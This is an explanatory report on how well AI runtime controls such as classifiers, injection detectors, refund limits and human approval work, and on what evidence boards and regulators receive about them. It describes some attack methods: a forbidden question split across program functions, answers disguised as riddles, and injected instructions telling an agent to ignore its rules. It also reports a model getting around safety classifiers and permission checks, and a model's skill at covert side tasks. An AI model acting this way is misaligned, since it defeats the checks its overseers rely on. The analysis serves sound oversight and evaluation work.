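# Evidence that AI runtime controls work, as reported to boards and regulators

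## What are AI runtime controls, and what would it mean for one to work?

AI runtime controls allow, block, delay, escalate or record what an AI system does while it is in use. Content filters are the best known. Others cap what a system may spend, or hold an action until a person approves it. Companies install these controls because training does not make a model behave reliably, and because some people who use the model or write the web pages it reads want it to misbehave.

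The need for runtime controls grew with agents, which are language models that can use tools to send an email, run a command on a computer or pay out money. An agent may finish a bad action before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does little until somebody acts on it. Organisations that deploy such systems tell their boards and regulators that runtime controls keep the systems safe, and they cite figures in support. Some of these figures help show whether harm has become less likely, but others show only that a control was active.

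The industry usually says "guardrail", which is a much looser term than "runtime control". *What are AI guardrails?*, an IBM explainer (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), uses it for cleaned training data, fine-tuning, encryption and corporate governance as well as for filters. A director who hears that guardrails are in place therefore learns very little about which measures the company uses.

### The main kinds

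A classifier is a small AI model that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the model's answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a working system that uses a classifier to detect risky biology requests to Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, and passes them to a weaker model. Both types of classifier can miss attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who disguised the input by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, and others who disguised the output by getting the model to answer in riddles. The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer against the request while the model is still producing the answer.

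Prompt-injection detectors scan a system's inputs for hostile instructions, such as a line in a customer's letter telling the agent to ignore its rules. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for example, scans documents, emails and web pages.

Permission limits check an agent's actions rather than judging text. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud business, an agent can issue refunds only through a gateway that permits amounts under $1,000. The gateway blocks a $2,000 refund even if someone has talked the agent into it, because the rule sits outside the agent's code. Writing "never refund more than $1,000" into the agent's instructions is weaker. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a prompt makes a bad action less likely but doesn't stop it if the agent proposes it anyway.

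Human approval requires a person to confirm an action before the system takes it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an agent that carries out tasks on websites, lists explicit user confirmation before steps such as completing a purchase. Monitoring works on a longer timescale. The company running the system searches past conversations for patterns of misuse, as Anthropic does according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, and can then ban the accounts responsible. A ban comes after at least some of the misuse, so its value lies in preventing what the user would have done next. Shutdown is the last resort. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused staff access to an internal model after unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, then restored limited access under closer monitoring.

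Operators usually use several runtime controls together. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes deployments that combine narrow credentials, spending caps, sandboxes, content filters and approval gates for irreversible actions. A figure for a single control therefore does not describe how the whole set performs.

### Objectives, controls, guardrails and evidence

People often confuse an aim with the controls that serve it and the records about those controls. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) separates four things. A governance objective is what the organisation wants, for example that nobody spends its money without authority. A technical control is a mechanism meant to serve that objective, such as restricted credentials or logging. A runtime guardrail, in Koch's narrow sense, is a technical control that intervenes during execution by allowing,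 denying, delaying, escalating or reshaping an action. Assurance evidence is anything that shows that controls exist, whether they ran and what effect they had, such as logs, signed attestations and incident reports.

Koch applies this to an agent that buys supplies for a company. One rule requires a person to approve purchases above €5,000. The guardrail is a gate that checks the amount and the approver's identity before the order is sent, and the evidence is an approval token with a name, a time and a log entry that nobody can alter afterwards. The ranking of suppliers must also stay fair and open to challenge. Koch assigns this requirement to the design of the ranking, periodic audit and human review instead of a runtime guardrail, because no rule precise enough for a machine to enforce captures fairness.

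Koch proposes a design method but has not tested it on live systems. The separation is still useful because it exposes a common problem, which is that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent has no meaningful runtime controls.

### Four claims inside "it works"

The US standards institute NIST asks assessors of security controls to determine whether the controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome", in the words of NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016). For AI controls it pays to split the desired outcome in two, which gives four claims:

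1. The control exists.
2. It operates.
3. It catches what it should.
4. Harm falls as a result.

Financial auditors already have terms for part of what it means for a control to work. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, distinguishes design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. A control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when operated as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it does operate as designed. For an AI control, that has to mean throughout the period and everywhere it should. An auditor can often judge the design of a refund limit by reading the rule, but a classifier has no such rule, so an auditor can judge its design only by testing it on cases.

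Suppose a bank's customer-service agent can issue refunds, and the board worries that fraudsters will talk the agent into refunds they are not owed. The bank adopts the $1,000 limit.

The refund limit can be in place without being enforced. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that engineers can attach the whole policy engine in a log-only mode, in which it evaluates every request and records its decision but blocks nothing. This is a sensible way to test a rule, but the list of policies will still show the refund limit as "ACTIVE", because that label describes the individual policy and the engine's setting overrides it. A manager could put an accurate screenshot of that list in the board's papers while the agent pays out $2,000 refunds. Operator's purchase confirmations seem to have failed in a similar way. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, the agent reportedly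 spent $31.43 on a grocery delivery for a user who had asked only for a price comparison.

Now the bank switches enforcement on, and the gateway refuses every refund of $1,000 or more all year. A fraudster requests twenty refunds of $900 each and receives $18,000. The limit operated correctly, but its design was flawed because it checked each refund separately. A better rule would also limit the total. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes conditions that keep a running total under a budget within a session. That would stop this fraudster unless he opened a new session for each refund.

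Suppose the bank closes that gap too, and the agent now rejects nearly every fraudulent claim it receives. The fraudsters then ring the call centre, where staff pay them, so the bank loses as much as before even though the control catches what it should. Losses could also fall for reasons unrelated to the control, for instance because the police arrested the gang. To claim that the control reduced harm, the bank therefore needs to measure fraud losses across all channels and compare them with a baseline, such as losses among similar customers still covered by the old rules.

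### Activity measures and outcome measures

An activity measure counts what a control did, such as the number of prompts scanned, requests blocked, or alerts raised. An outcome measure estimates how much harm, or harmful output, still gets through. Activity measures can support the claim that a control operates, but they cannot show that it catches the right things, let alone that harm has fallen.

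*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), NIST's general guidance on security metrics, sorts measures into implementation, effectiveness, efficiency and impact. The share of systems with correctly configured passwords is an implementation measure. The change over five years in the share of incidents caused by badly configured access controls is an effectiveness measure, and a fair model for an AI outcome measure. Efficiency measures concern speed. The labels can mislead, because the guide's general example of an impact measure, the percentage of the budget that goes to security controls, measures spending.

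Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes both sorts of figure. Claude Code is a programming agent, and auto mode replaces the user's approval of each action with a classifier's. At one customer, the software firm Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a denial by the classifier, which the company offers as "evidence it's doing real work". The figure isn't evidence of that, because a classifier that blocked harmless commands at random could produce the same 10%.

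A second figure comes closer to measuring an outcome, because it is about harm. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions, so neither percentage is the rate of harm in ordinary use. The people who chose auto mode may also have differed from those who did not.

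### The four outcomes of a check

Testing whether a control catches what it should requires counting the two kinds of mistake it can make. Suppose the bank's agent receives 10,000 refund requests, 100 of them fraudulent, and a fraud detector produces the following (invented) results.

| | Detector blocks | Detector allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent request | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
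| Honest request | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the control catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly blocks, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked cases that were harmful, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. Most of the customers this fraud detector blocks are honest, despite its high recall and low false positive rate, because honest customers far outnumber fraudulent ones.

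Precision depends on how common attacks are in the traffic as much as on the detector. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, one detector's precision was 89.3% when one input in ten was an attack. At one in a thousand, which is closer to real traffic, its precision would be 7.0%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors by their recall at a false positive rate of 1%, because an operator who screens everything an agent's tools return will see far more harmless material than attacks.

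High recall by itself is easy to achieve, since a control that blocks everything has 100% recall. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) includes two detectors with almost equal recall, 88.8% and 90.0%. The first wrongly flagged 7% of harmless inputs and the second 69%. A report that gave only recall would make the second look slightly better.

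Reports also sometimes omit recall, the share of harmful content that a control catches. Anthropic announced that a new version of its biology classifier had cut the number of requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to exclude harmless uses and checked that the new version would still "generally" trigger on harmful content, but it did not publish recall. A less sensitive classifier would also divert fewer requests, so the 85% figure doesn't show how much protection remains.

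False negatives are the hardest of the four numbers to get. The bank's staff can review the 585 blocked requests and separate the frauds from the mistakes, but the ten frauds that got through are unmarked among 9,405 honest requests. To estimate how many frauds the control misses, someone must either check a sample of the requests it allowed or plant requests already known to be fraudulent.

Anthropic has tested how well human approval works as a control. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, which might mean that they are careless or that nearly all the requests are safe. So the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was for a plainly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. This is usually called approval fatigue, which Anthropic's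 *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers might have taken more care if their own code had been at stake. Still, 13.6% is poor recall for a control that many organisations rely on as their final safeguard.

### Why a board depends on other people's figures

A company's directors can do almost none of this themselves. They do not see the traffic, they cannot mount an attack, and they meet a few times a year. They get a number that depends on choices made by the people who run the control, who have reasons to want a good one. Those people decide which cases count as harmful, where to set the threshold, and whether to report the recall or the false positive rate.

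Auto mode shows how much the choice of cases matters. Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in real traffic. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a considerably higher miss rate, largely because the classifier did not monitor edits to files. The evaluation used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so its result does not refute the 17%. But a board that had only Anthropic's figure would have had no reason to ask about file edits.

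Auditors of financial controls have long faced the same dependence, and their rules for handling it apply well to AI runtime controls. The PCAOB ranks the tests of a control from weakest to strongest: asking the staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking alone is never sufficient evidence that a control is effective. Auditors also should not use the work of people who lack objectivity, however competent they are. Schroeder and colleagues similarly recommend that someone other than the information's owner collect security figures, where the organisation is large enough.

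By that ranking, a board that hears from its head of AI that the filters are working has the weakest kind of evidence. The strongest kind is easy to get for the refund limit: someone from outside the team asks the live agent for $2,000 and checks whether the money arrives. Testing a classifier takes far more work because it requires hundreds of planted cases, both harmful and harmless, and the directors must still rely on someone's judgement that the cases resemble what real attackers will try.

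## What evidence do boards and regulators receive?

Directors learn about AI controls from their staff's dashboards and internal audit reports, and from documents called system cards, which the companies that supply the models provide. Regulators receive whatever reports the law requires, along with safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will manage the most serious risks. Most of these documents describe what a company does about risk, and some give test results. Hardly any contain evidence that harm has fallen, partly because the law rarely requires it.

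### Dashboards and internal audit

A board dashboard condenses a company's risks into a page or two of figures. Companies rarely publish theirs, so outsiders know them mostly through consultants and analysts. *Beyond the Data Dump* (2026), a report on cybersecurity in general by the market-research firm IDC, describes boards that routinely see counts of firewall blocks and software vulnerabilities, because security teams already collect these for their daily work. Executives who ask whether the company is all right get statistics about software patches. A single figure for blocked data transfers can take up an hour of a board meeting without leading to any decision.

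IDC cites no survey showing how common this is, and it advises readers to buy reporting software, a market it covers. But AI controls probably have the same problem, because a filter's blocks are far easier to count than its misses.

For software that stops staff from sending confidential data outside the company, IDC recommends reporting outcomes: whether staff behave differently, whether less data leaks and how much risk remains. Its suggested questions about AI are weaker. Directors should be able to confirm that AI systems are governed, that someone measures AI risk and that someone manages AI incidents. A company could truthfully answer yes to all of these without knowing the recall of any of its filters.

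Internal auditors are employees who check the company's controls. They normally report to a committee of the board so that the managers they check cannot suppress the findings. Their reports list the controls they examined, the faults they found and what managers have agreed to fix. The usefulness of a report as evidence about an AI control depends on which tests the auditors ran. For example, confirming that an approval policy exists and that the logs contain approvals does not test whether the approvers would refuse a dangerous request.

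### What a system card contains

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing their tests of its abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is a fair example, although Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer versions in November. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted customers.

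The card is more than 200 pages long and opens with a four-page summary, the part a busy director is most likely to read. The summary's main findings on safeguards follow. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

| Subject | Finding in the summary | Figure needed to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless cyber requests blocked | Fewer than Fable 5 at launch, though the safeguards trigger more readily than Opus 5's | False positive rate |
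| Jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards | No evidence of one of critical severity | Effort spent searching, and the number of less severe ones |
| Plainly harmful requests | Undesirable answers somewhat more often than from recent models | Rate of undesirable answers |
| Prompt injection | Anthropic's most robust model so far on one external benchmark | Attack success rate |
| Model working around controls inside Anthropic | Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Share of such cases that the monitoring catches |

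Only the last row has a number. The summary gives no recall or false positive rate for any classifier, and no attack success rate. The body of the card has more detail, with separate sections on how robust the cyber safeguards are and on prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing. A board paper based on the summary would have only comparisons, which are hard to use without a starting point. For example, "fewer false positives" could mean the rate fell from 10% to 9% or from 10% to 1%.

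The 0.01% covers cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched further agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic found that the model did this to finish users' tasks and not for any purpose of its own. The figure includes only cases that the monitoring caught. Anthropic also reports in the summary that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, in which case the true share could be higher.

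Readers also need to check which version of the model each test used. Anthropic ran the harmful-request tests on Mythos 5.1, so the results show what the model itself refuses, without the extra classifiers around Fable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when working as an agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic ran that test without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The result helps readers judge how much the safeguards need to block, but it would mislead a director who took it for the product's failure rate.

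The Opus 5.5 card likewise reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring that is depends on how hard people looked for one. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A board briefing based on the first version would not have included this warning.

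Shorter documents for the public omit still more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model reports that the model is the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and that OpenAI has "significantly strengthened" its protections in response. Readers can't tell from this whether the residual risk went up or down, because both the danger and the protection have grown. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That is an activity measure, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the requests caught are harmless.

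Much of this evidence comes from the developer. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, though outsiders also tested some of the safeguards. When a board hears that a model has had an external evaluation, it should ask what the outsiders evaluated. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had access to Opus 5.5 over ten business days before its release, to test whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR states in its summary that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text. METR discloses all of this, but a one-line summary in a board paper could easily leave it out.

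Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. It says these reports go beyond system cards because they cover its safeguards and security as well as the properties of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its reasoning as numbered claims, much like a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Several claims concern misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from misalignment it already knows about is "likely to be mitigated", but only "somewhat likely" to be if the misalignment is pervasive and still unknown. These are claims about effect, which is what a board most needs, but "somewhat likely" covers a wide range of probabilities.

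### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a group of developers each promised to publish one, and twelve have done so. Anthropic describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary.

Such a policy works best as a set of if-then rules. If a model becomes able to do some dangerous thing, the safeguards must meet a stated standard, and if they cannot, the company must stop. The standard could be a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A regulator could compare such a promise with test results to see whether the company had kept it.

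The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, examined what the companies had committed to in the twelve frameworks. They scored every company on 65 criteria from an earlier paper, which adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% if it did not mention a subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

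The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The scores on whether safeguards are sufficient were as follows:

| Criterion | Highest score | Companies with that score |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse | 10% | Not singled out |
| Proof that those safeguards meet their threshold | 25% | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
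| Outside verification of those safeguards | 25% | G42, OpenAI |
| Proof that security against theft of the model meets its threshold | 50% | Amazon |
| A commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All twelve |

A score of 25% means that a company's framework touches on the subject without much detail, not that the company has proved a quarter of its case. Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft each got 25% for promising to produce evidence later. Anthropic promised to stress-test its safeguards, and Amazon and Microsoft promised to evaluate their models again with the safeguards in place. Amazon's higher score for security reflects its use of formal methods, which are mathematical checks that software behaves as specified. Nobody has a comparable method for showing that a language model will withstand every jailbreak.

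The study has several weaknesses as a guide to what companies do. It scores only their written frameworks, so it may underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that breaks its commitments. The researchers mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, and one of the researchers led the earlier paper that supplied the criteria. The researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational. They scored a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten and which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

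Still, the finding on thresholds requires little judgement, because it depends on whether a framework contains a number. No company's framework contained a number that would let an outsider conclude that the company's safeguards against misuse had failed.

Much of the wording in the frameworks is also loose. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. They also found that seven frameworks give internal audit no role. Those seven policies don't ensure that directors get a report on the safeguards from anyone inside the company except the people who run them.

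### What the law requires companies to show

Several laws now use these frameworks or require something similar. A law can require a process, such as assessing risks before release. It can also require test results or proof that the safeguards work as claimed. The main laws on the most capable models and on AI in sensitive uses compare as follows.

| Rules | Apply from | Process | Test results | Proof of effect |
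|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | Summaries of risk assessments | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Close to California's | Close to California's | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Assess and reduce the risks | Documented evaluations, including adversarial tests | None |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | August 2025, for companies that sign | Write a framework and follow it | Tests of the model and its safeguards | A written case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
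| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 at the earliest | Manage risk throughout the system's life | Tests against thresholds set in advance | The provider's own judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |

California's SB 53 applies in full to large developers of frontier models. Before releasing a new model, these developers must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Each developer's framework must also describe its approach to using third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. The law sets no standard that the safeguards must meet.

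As Stelling and colleagues note, SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Loose wording in a framework therefore has legal consequences. A company can hardly break a promise to "consider" further safeguards, whereas a jailbreak success rate of 2% would break a promise to stay below 1%. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage companies from publishing figures they know to be wrong.

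New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have come closer to requiring developers to show that their safeguards work, because a developer with weak safeguards could not have complied just by following a procedure. The governor and legislators then agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

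Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most powerful ones. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Regulators can therefore expect to see test results, but Article 55 does not set how good those results must be.

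The Code of Practice fills in some of the detail, and a company can demonstrate compliance with the Act by signing it. Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a model report around the time of release. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable and describe when that justification would no longer hold. Signatories must also examine whether their safeguards work as planned and how far people can get around them, with deeper testing the more the argument for release relies on those safeguards. This rule is sensible because a company that relies on filters to stop its model from helping someone build a weapon depends almost entirely on their strength, which matters little if the company's case is that the model is incapable of helping.

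The Code also requires independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Of the texts compared here, the Code comes closest to requiring proof that controls work. But the company decides how much risk is acceptable and writes the argument that it has stayed within that limit. The AI Office receives the full report, while the public may get only a summary. A bank that buys the model would usually have to rely on the system card.

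The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for. They cover AI used to sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, but would not normally cover an agent that issues refunds. A provider must reduce the risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. Setting thresholds first stops a provider from fitting them to its results, although it can still choose easy ones. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May of that year, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

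The US federal government has relied on access instead. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Early access lets officials run their own tests, but a company that tells its board it has granted access has not yet reported how its safeguards performed.

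### Banks and the gap in their model guidance

Bank regulators have published guidance on evidence about models since 2011. In its version, known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve told banks to have their models validated by people independent of those who built them, and to compare the models' outputs with what later happened, which is called outcomes analysis. For a credit model, this means checking whether the borrowers it rated as safe repaid their loans.

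On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced this guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance keeps validation and outcomes analysis, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also not enforceable, and the OCC states that failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization".

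The guidance's new definition of a model covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, which would probably include a conventional statistical fraud detector. The refund agent described earlier falls outside the guidance because it is generative AI. The fixed $1,000 limit on refunds is also excluded, because it is a simple rule with no such theory behind it. The bank's board could therefore receive a full validation report on the fraud detector and nothing comparable on the agent, although the agent is the part that fraudsters can talk into a mistake.

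The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell interprets the exclusion as leaving generative and agentic AI subject to the general risk-management and governance expectations for banks. Those expectations require a bank to manage the risks of its agents, but they do not specify how to validate a language model or what would count as evidence that a prompt-injection filter works. An opinion article in American Banker criticizes regulators for leaving bankers to resolve many such questions themselves, especially about agents. The OCC's bulletin announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models. For now, each bank must decide what evidence about its agents to give its board.

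## What does a block rate show?

A block rate measures a control's activity. On its own, it doesn't show how many blocks were correct or how much harm the control missed.

### What a dashboard counts

Netskope sells security software that checks the prompts employees send to AI applications such as ChatGPT and the responses they get back. Its manual *AI Guardrails Dashboard* explains each figure on the product's reporting screen. "Total Prompt/Response Detected" counts the prompts and responses that the product flagged, "Total Blocked" counts those it stopped, and "Allowed (Monitored)" counts those it flagged but let through because the customer had set the policy to record rather than block.

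All of these figures come from alerts. A harmful prompt that the product fails to recognise raises no alert, so it doesn't appear on the screen. "Allowed (Monitored)" counts detections that the customer chose not to act on, so it is not a count of misses. Harmless prompts that raised no alert are missing too, so a reader can't work out what share of all traffic the product blocked.

Netskope calls Total Blocked "a core policy efficacy metric", but its explanation supports only the narrower claim that a high number of blocks relative to detections means policies are blocking activity and not just monitoring it. This ratio can reveal a refund limit left in log-only mode. However, a customer who set every policy to block would score 100% even if the product recognised hardly any attacks.

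The manual's demonstration data show that a detection count can mean little. The most common keywords behind the detections include "green" and "blue", and Netskope acknowledges that such harmless words may indicate false positives. The data also show 13 detections for ChatGPT, 3 for Google Gemini, and 16 for one user. A director who saw only "16 detections" could not tell whether they came from one curious employee or sixteen attackers. Netskope notes that executive reports frequently use this count.

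### A share of all traffic or a share of known attacks

Turning the count into a percentage helps only if the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Anthropic states that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. That figure is a share of all traffic, as is the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues give for their classifiers. Customers can use such figures to see how often a control will interrupt them, but not how well it catches attacks, because nobody has sorted the traffic into harmful and harmless.

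To measure the share of known attacks that a control blocks, testers collect requests already known to be harmful, send them through the control and count the blocks. The result is the control's recall on that collection. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after withdrawing it in June 2026, it reported that a new classifier blocked a bypass technique found by Amazon researchers in over 99% of cases, a rate that applies only to that technique.

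A block rate is more useful when it comes from a broader collection of requests, though the collection can be too easy. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cyber requests, meaning they reached the top of the scale, so the test cannot measure any further improvement. This result is good evidence that the classifiers recognise the kinds of request in the test, but little evidence of how they handle disguised ones.

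A block rate is also more informative alongside the result without the control. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a test of the company's own guardrail software on a chatbot, using 215 conversations compiled by its staff. With three guardrails running, the system detected 98.9% of policy violations. With none, it detected 75%, presumably because the underlying model followed its instructions and refused many of the requests. The guardrails therefore cut the undetected share from 25% to about 1%, but a board that saw only the 98.9% would also credit them with the 75% that the system detected without them. The results omit the false positive rate.

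### How the number can rise while protection collapses

Suppose a company's AI system receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. The company replaces its filter with a worse one, and traffic stays the same.

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 1% |
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 450 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 | 9,990 |
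| Total blocks | 5,895 | 10,440 |
| Share of blocks that were correct | 15% | 4% |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 550 |

The number of blocks rises by 77%, which a manager could present as stronger enforcement, but the number of harmful requests that get through rises more than fivefold. A perfect filter would have looked worst on the dashboard because it would have blocked only 1,000 requests.

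As with the bank's fraud detector, the reason is that harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If *N* is the number of requests, *p* the share that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

blocks = *N* × [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

Here *p* is 0.001. Raising recall from 0% to 100% would add 1,000 blocks, and raising the false positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point would add 999, so the block count mostly measures false positives. The old filter's 5,895 blocks are compatible with any recall, from 0% with a false positive rate of 0.59% to 100% with a rate of 0.49%.

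*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of software that detects break-ins to computer systems.

A block rate also depends heavily on its denominator. For the same month, the company could truthfully report that its old filter blocked 0.6% of all requests, 90% of harmful requests, or 100% of the requests it flagged.

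### What else moves a block count

A block count can change even when nobody has touched the filter. If attackers send twice as many harmful requests, the old filter's blocks rise by only about 15%, to 6,795, while its misses double to 200. Blocks can also fall, either because attackers have given up or because they may have found a way past the filter. In the second case, the lower count looks like an improvement even though harm has increased.

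New users also affect the number of blocks. If traffic doubles and the mix of requests stays the same, blocks double. Dividing blocks by requests corrects for the extra traffic, but not for a change in who is using the system. A company that gives an AI system to its security team should expect many more blocks, because the team's legitimate work looks like an attacker's.

One person can generate many blocks by trying again. An attacker might reword a request fifty times, and so might a biology student who can't see what was wrong with the question. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a user who switches back to Fable after a block may also trigger another one, because the original request is still in the conversation. Fable's classifiers also check web pages, files and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger a block without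 typing anything suspicious. Counting distinct users or incidents would remove some of the repeats.

The last common reason for a block rate to change is that the rules changed. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for security flaws, which Anthropic sees as mainly defensive work. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. Any fall in blocks from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is therefore partly due to the looser rule, as well as to any gain in the classifiers' accuracy.

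### Thresholds and the safety margin

Classifiers usually score each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the operator chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering this threshold blocks more requests, both harmful and harmless. If only the threshold changes, a higher block count means that recall is at least as good as before. To draw that conclusion, readers need to know that the classifier, the rules and the traffic stayed the same.

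The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin falls mostly in the third of Anthropic's four categories of cyber requests.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
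|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its defences | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging a program | Allow, though the margin catches some |

The margin blocks harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are. It also limits the effect of weak jailbreaks, because moving the boundary a little gives the user access only to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 were of this kind.

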